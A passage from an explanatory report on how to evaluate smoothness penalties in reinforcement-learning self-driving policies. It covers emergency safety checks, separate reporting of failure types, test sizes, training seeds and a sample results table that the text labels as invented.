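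Kamran and colleagues limit the policy's jerk but allow the safety system a wider range for emergencies. The policy can change the car's acceleration only gently, with a jerk of −1.5, 0 or 1.5 m/s³. If the safety check rejects its choice, the safety system can use up to 5 m/s³. The policy's only rewards are +1 for reaching its goal and −1 for choosing an action the check rejects. A rejection also ends the training episode.

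With an ordinary smoothness penalty, a policy in danger can avoid the penalty by braking too little. In this design, the safety system takes over regardless of the action the policy chooses, so the policy can avoid the penalty only by staying out of situations that call for an emergency manoeuvre. It still has an incentive to slow down early, but none to accept a crash.

The emergency limit of 5 m/s³ equals the jerk limit in Uber's Tempe car. But Kamran and colleagues designed their safety check on the assumption that a fast car could be hidden behind every obstacle, so it intervenes much earlier than Uber's system did. When they raised the emergency jerk limit for a rule-based policy, the car crossed intersections faster and less smoothly. With this kind of check, stronger emergency manoeuvres mainly let the car drive less cautiously beforehand.

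The caution can make the car slow. The table shows the results with accurate sensors. "Interference" adds up the squared jerk of the emergency manoeuvres in each episode, so lower values mean a smoother ride:

| Policy | Average crossing time | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 7.7 s | 83.6 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 20.0 s | 10.8 |
| Risk-adjustable, fastest setting | 9.8 s | 25.0 |
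| Risk-adjustable, smoothest setting | 11.7 s | 10.0 |

The standard policy learned to avoid interventions by waiting. The risk-adjustable policy learns the range of possible returns for each action instead of only the average, and a setting determines how heavily it weighs bad outcomes. At its smoothest setting, it had about an eighth of the rule-based policy's interference and took four seconds longer to cross. Kamran and colleagues picked the best of ten settings for each measure after seeing the results, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

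A separate emergency system also has to recognise the danger. The check considers cars on known lanes and allows for limited errors in their measured distance and speed. It would not have protected the pedestrian in Tempe, whose path the software could not predict. A system that reacts to objects that are not there will brake hard, and further training of the driving policy cannot remove that fault. Hu and colleagues' execution layer reduces this risk by waiting until several successive updates show a short time to collision before braking fully, but each additional update delays the response to a real emergency.

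## What should evaluators report?

To show what a smoothness penalty does, evaluators should train agents at several penalty weights, including zero, and repeat the training several times at each weight. They should test the agents in emergencies as well as on ordinary routes. They should report each kind of failure separately, because a combined score can rise while collisions become more common. Most current benchmarks have too few routes to detect a small change in a low collision rate.

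Researchers have no standard way of reporting these results. Delavari and colleagues counted 95 different evaluation measures in their review of work in CARLA. Even a familiar name can mislead readers, as in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), where "route completion" means the number of routes a car finishes in one episode, not the share of a route that it covers.

Published guidance largely agrees that researchers should describe the whole training setup, repeat the training and keep outcomes separate. A limited literature search found no protocol for smoothness penalties in particular, so some of the items below are inferences from how these penalties work:

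| What to report | Error it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward, discount factor, time step and termination rules | Comparing weights that mean different things | Published guidance |
| Several weights, including zero | Blaming or crediting the penalty for other changes | Published practice |
| Break-even crash probability at each weight | Treating equal weights as equally strong | Inference |
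| Several training seeds and equal budgets | Mistaking luck or extra training for an effect | Published guidance |
| Each type of failure | Missing extra collisions behind better progress | Published practice |
| Smoothness while moving | Rating a stuck car as smooth | Published practice |
| Separate smoothness figures for emergencies | Mistaking weak emergency braking for comfort | Inference |
| Braking delay, peak braking and unused escapes | Missing the reason for a crash | Inference |

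### Training

Knox and colleagues recommend publishing the full reward, the termination rules, the discount factor and the length of a time step. For the ten papers they studied most closely, they usually had to get details from the authors. They also recommend reporting the return with and without any terms that only guide learning. Reporting the return with and without a smoothness penalty is also useful, because raising the penalty's weight lowers the total reward even if the car drives exactly as before.

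The weights in a sweep should cover a wide range, for example with each one three times the last. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, advise researchers to check whether the best setting lies at the edge of the range they tested. It is also useful to check whether collisions have increased at the highest weight. If they haven't, the sweep may have stopped too early. Converting each weight into a break-even crash probability, such as the 22.5% for the merging study's highest weight, makes studies easier to compare.

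Evaluators should also train with several seeds at each weight. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting values. All runs should have the same number of simulator steps. Patterson and colleagues prefer this to an equal number of episodes, because one program may take 9,999 steps in its first episode while another takes 100. A smoothness penalty could create such a difference by making the car drive more slowly.

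Other training settings can matter more than the penalty. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety limits, reports that lowering one setting of the training algorithm raised three methods' reward on a task from 25–34 to about 81. If an evaluator tunes the settings at a penalty weight of zero and reuses them at every other weight, poor tuning could look like an effect of the penalty. Evaluators should therefore do the same amount of tuning at every weight.

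Training usually produces many saved versions of a policy, and picking the one with the best test result would favour lucky ones. *Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026) applies the same selection rule to every method it compares. Failed training runs should stay in the results, because a penalty that sometimes prevents learning has a drawback.

### Outcomes on ordinary routes

Evaluators should report whether each episode ended in an arrival, a collision, a departure from the road, a timeout or another named ending. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) records arrivals, road departures and at-fault collisions separately. Evaluators should report the termination rules alongside these figures because the rules affect route completion. For example, Khanzada and Kwon end an episode if the car collides, keeps driving off the road or in the wrong lane, drives slowly for too long, or takes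 too long overall.

Evaluators should not exclude a run because the car drove badly. *WZPlanner* (2026) includes blocked, off-route and crashed runs in its averages. *MOVER* (2026) reports software crashes separately from driving failures.

Evaluators should report collisions both per route and per kilometre, since a car can crash more per route just by driving further. *DriveVLM-RL* also reports collisions per 1,000 time steps. That rate can favour slow driving. If two cars crash equally often per kilometre, the one driving at half the speed has half as many crashes per step.

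Evaluators should report which vehicle struck the other and who was at fault, because the total number of collisions can stay the same while the types of collision change. Needless hard braking leads to the car being hit from behind, while weak braking leads to it hitting what is in front. Suppose a smoothness penalty reduces rear hits from 10 to 4 and raises frontal hits from 10 to 16. The total is still 20, but the car has become much worse at stopping. Evaluators should also report the impact speed and whether the car hit a pedestrian, a vehicle or a fixed object.

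A combined score is useful only when reported with these figures. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) moved two parked cars together until the gap was too narrow to drive through. The program SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 runs with the gap blocked, and its driving score averaged 52.2. The three programs that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Another program that never stopped scored 36.1, so the score did not consistently favour either stopping or driving on.

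### Smoothness

Evaluators should measure acceleration and jerk from the car's actual motion. *Comfort by Construction* does this because a car can exceed comfort limits even when its commands stay within them.

Some programs plan several commands ahead. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes the jerk within each of these plans from the jerk between the commands the car carries out. Suppose a program plans to accelerate steadily at 1 m/s², then a tenth of a second later plans to brake steadily at 1 m/s². Each plan has zero jerk, but switching from the first to the second produces a jerk of 20 m/s³.

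Evaluators should calculate the figures only over time when the car is moving, as Hu and colleagues do in their tests, and also report the share of time it stands still. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* counts every step until the episode ends, which excludes the time after a crash but includes the time a car spends stuck.

An average can hide rare, violent movements, so evaluators should also report high percentiles. Even these can miss emergency braking, because two seconds of hard braking in a ten-minute drive make up only 0.3% of the time. A policy could halve its emergency braking without changing the 95th or 99th percentile, so evaluators should report figures for emergencies separately.

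### Tests for emergencies

Three useful hazards to test are a car that cuts in suddenly, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van, and a car ahead that brakes hard. *HCRMP* (2025) tests driving around a hidden pedestrian as well as ordinary overtaking and merging. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same location. Evaluators could use such pairs to compare driving with and without a hazard.

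Evaluators should report results from ordinary and dangerous tests separately. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving in Photorealistic Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) uses both kinds of test, but one of its measures multiplies route completion in the ordinary tests by the share of dangerous tests without a collision. A car with 80% completion and a 40% collision rate therefore gets the same score, 48%, as a car with 96% completion and a 50% collision rate.

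Evaluators should also vary the difficulty of each hazard. Bulat and colleagues do this by changing one measured factor, such as the width of a gap, and finding the value at which a program's behaviour changes. They include cases where the car should go and cases where it should stop, so that a program cannot do well by always going or always stopping.

Evaluators could use the same method to measure how a smoothness penalty affects braking. A car travelling at 15 m/s must brake hard if an obstacle appears between about 14 and 35 metres ahead. Evaluators could vary this distance and find the point at which the car avoids half the collisions. If that distance rose from 16 metres with a penalty weight of zero to 25 metres with a higher weight, the penalty would have reduced the car's safety margin by nine metres. Evaluators could also test harmless cases, such as a pedestrian who stays on the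 kerb, to see whether the car brakes needlessly.

Evaluators should report results for more than one kind of hazard. TFv6, the best learned program in Bulat and colleagues' tests, stopped at all 12 blocked gaps but waited in only six of the 29 cases where a gap in oncoming traffic was too short to use.

Evaluators should define an emergency as starting when the hazard appears, not when the time to collision becomes low. A cautious car has fewer close calls, so selecting only close calls would leave out many of the cases it handled well. Evaluators should also report the car's speed when the hazard appears, because slowing down beforehand makes an emergency easier to handle. Starting some tests at a fixed speed would separate the effect of this caution from the effect of the car's response to the hazard.

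### Why the car crashed

A collision rate does not show whether the car braked too late or too gently. Suppose an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s:

| Response | Delay before braking | Peak deceleration | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and hard | None | 8 m/s² | No impact |
| Late and hard | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 18 km/h |
| Prompt and gentle | None | 4 m/s² | 29 km/h |
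| No braking | Never brakes | 0 | 54 km/h |

A policy that brakes promptly but gently may be avoiding the smoothness penalty. A late response could also come from poor detection, so evaluators should measure braking delay from the moment the hazard becomes visible to the car's sensors. They should separately count runs in which the car never brakes, since these have no delay to average.

The minimum time to collision shows near misses that a collision count leaves out. The hardest braking by other drivers also shows these near misses, but the merging study's success count did not include it.

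Evaluators should also check whether the car could have avoided the crash. They can rewind the simulation to the moment the hazard became visible and replace the policy's actions with full braking, or with a swerve if there is free space. If either prevents the collision without causing another, the original crash was avoidable. The simulator must be able to reproduce the situation for this test to work. When Bulat and colleagues repeated one CARLA test, the runs matched exactly until a collision and then diverged, with final driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2.

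### How many test episodes?

Suppose one agent crashes in 1% of episodes and another in 2%. The usual approximation for the number of episodes needed per agent is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0295}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The episodes have to be independent.

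A test with no collisions also needs many episodes to show that the collision rate is low. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of no collisions in 300 episodes is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so such a result cannot rule out a rate close to 1%.

Most benchmarks are much smaller than this. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) gives the sizes of three CARLA test sets, and Jaeger and colleagues give the size of the nuPlan set. The last column shows how high one agent's collision rate would have to be for a single pass to distinguish it reliably from 1%:

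| Test set | Routes or scenes | Rate distinguishable from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Official CARLA validation | 20 | About 30% |
| Longest6 v2 | 36 | About 20% |
| Bench2Drive | 220 | About 6% |
| nuPlan Val14 | 1,118 | About 2.6% |

The figures for the smallest sets are rough, because the approximation works poorly when there are few collisions.

Even a few long routes can provide enough driving distance to compare collision rates. The 20 validation routes average 12.4 km, for a total of 248 km, while all of Bench2Drive covers about 33 km. If collisions occur independently, distinguishing a rate of 0.1 collisions per kilometre from 0.2 takes about 235 km per agent. One pass over the long routes covers that distance, compared with about seven passes over Bench2Drive.

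Repeating Bench2Drive 11 times would provide over 2,400 runs, but they would not be independent, because each route contains the same hazard every time. Testing every agent on the same routes and comparing them route by route partly addresses this. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) compares models on matched episodes in this way and corrects for multiple comparisons. Without a correction, four independent tests of a penalty with no effect, each at the 5% significance level, would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive.

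Emergency tests need fewer episodes than tests on ordinary routes because crashes are more common in them. Distinguishing a 10% collision rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 episodes per agent. If a smoothness penalty weakens emergency braking, the effect should therefore be easier to detect in emergency tests.

### Why test episodes do not replace training seeds

More test episodes give a more precise estimate of one trained policy's collision rate, but they don't show what rate another policy trained with the same penalty would have. Patterson and colleagues compare a trained agent to a single rat and a training method to a subspecies. Running one rat through a maze thousands of times would reveal little about how much rats of that subspecies differ from one another.

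Suppose that training at one weight produces policies with an average collision rate of 2%, but that the true rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If a researcher trains $k$ policies and tests each on $n$ episodes, the standard error of the average rate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01^2}{k} + \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{kn}}$$

| Training seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Standard error |
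|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 | 2,300 | 1.04 points |
| 1 | 23,000 | 23,000 | 1.00 points |
| 5 | 460 | 2,300 | 0.53 points |
| 10 | 230 | 2,300 | 0.43 points |

Running ten times as many tests on one policy barely reduces the error, while dividing the original 2,300 episodes among five policies halves it. With this much variation between policies, reliably distinguishing average collision rates of 1% and 2% would take about 17 training seeds per penalty weight, even with unlimited testing. The merging study has the same limitation because its 19,000 test episodes per weight came from one policy.

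Variation between seeds differs greatly from study to study. When Jaeger and colleagues trained the earlier system Roach with five seeds, its average driving score was 22, with a standard deviation of 14. A 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 5 to 39. The collision rates in *Comfort by Construction* varied by only a few hundredths of a percentage point across three seeds.

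Studies of reinforcement learning disagree about how many seeds are enough, and an interval can stop shrinking long before it is reliable. In *CRAX*, the 95% interval shrank from about 90% of the average score with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, then narrowed little. But on two tasks the first three runs happened to agree, which made the interval misleadingly narrow. *Position* (2024), which examines the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that one common type of interval needed at least 100 seeds to be reliable.

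Five seeds per weight is a reasonable minimum, with more if the results vary widely. Jaeger and colleagues' largest CARLA training run took a week on a machine with eight GPUs, so training five weights with five seeds each would take 25 weeks on that machine. Their smaller runs took 22 hours on one GPU, and the same sweep at that scale would take about 23 days. A researcher could do the full sweep at the smaller scale, then repeat only the zero weight and the most promising weight at full scale. The larger runs are still necessary because the effect of a reward can change with the amount of training.

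A policy that takes the penalty weight as an input still counts as one seed, however many weights it covers.

The analysis should treat each seed as one result. Khanzada and Kwon calculate their intervals across five training seeds. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of language agents, resamples the seeds first and then the test cases within each seed, so its interval includes variation from both. It describes the interval as only approximate with three seeds.

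*MOVER* shows how uncertain results from three seeds can be. Its driving score was higher than a matched control's for all three seeds, by 0.94 points on average, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.15 to 2.02, so the result is compatible with no improvement.

### A sample report

The numbers below are invented. They describe ten training seeds at each of three penalty weights, with 500 ordinary routes and 300 emergencies per seed. Each ordinary route is 1 km long and ends at the first collision, so the percentage of routes with a collision equals the number of collisions per 100 routes. In every emergency, the car could avoid the crash by braking hard at once. The ± values are 95% intervals across training seeds, and a full report would give them for every row.

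A smoothness penalty weight of 0.001 makes ordinary driving much smoother and helps more cars arrive, with no sign of extra collisions. A weight of 0.01 gives the best driving score and the lowest jerk, but the car brakes later and more gently in emergencies and crashes almost three times as often.

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.001 | Weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary routes** | | | |
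| Arrived | 88.0% | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| Collided | 2.0% ± 0.5 | 2.0% ± 0.5 | 3.5% ± 0.9 |
| Left the road | 6.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Ran out of time | 4.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Average route completion | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| At-fault collisions | 1.2% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Driving score | 92.6 | 95.6 | 96.3 |
| Average jerk while moving | 4.0 m/s³ | 1.5 m/s³ | 1.2 m/s³ |
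| Jerk while moving, 95th percentile | 12.0 m/s³ | 4.5 m/s³ | 3.5 m/s³ |
| Time standing still | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| **Emergencies** | | | |
| Collided | 5% ± 1.5 | 5% ± 1.5 | 14% ± 4 |
| Hit a pedestrian | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Hit a vehicle | 3% | 3% | 8% |
| Median impact speed | 15 km/h | 16 km/h | 28 km/h |
| Median delay before braking | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 0.7 s |
| Never braked | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Median peak deceleration | 7.6 m/s² | 7.4 m/s² | 5.1 m/s² |
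| Jerk, 95th percentile | 31 m/s³ | 28 m/s³ | 14 m/s³ |
| Median minimum time to collision | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 0.7 s |
| Crashed with an escape unused | 5% | 5% | 14% |
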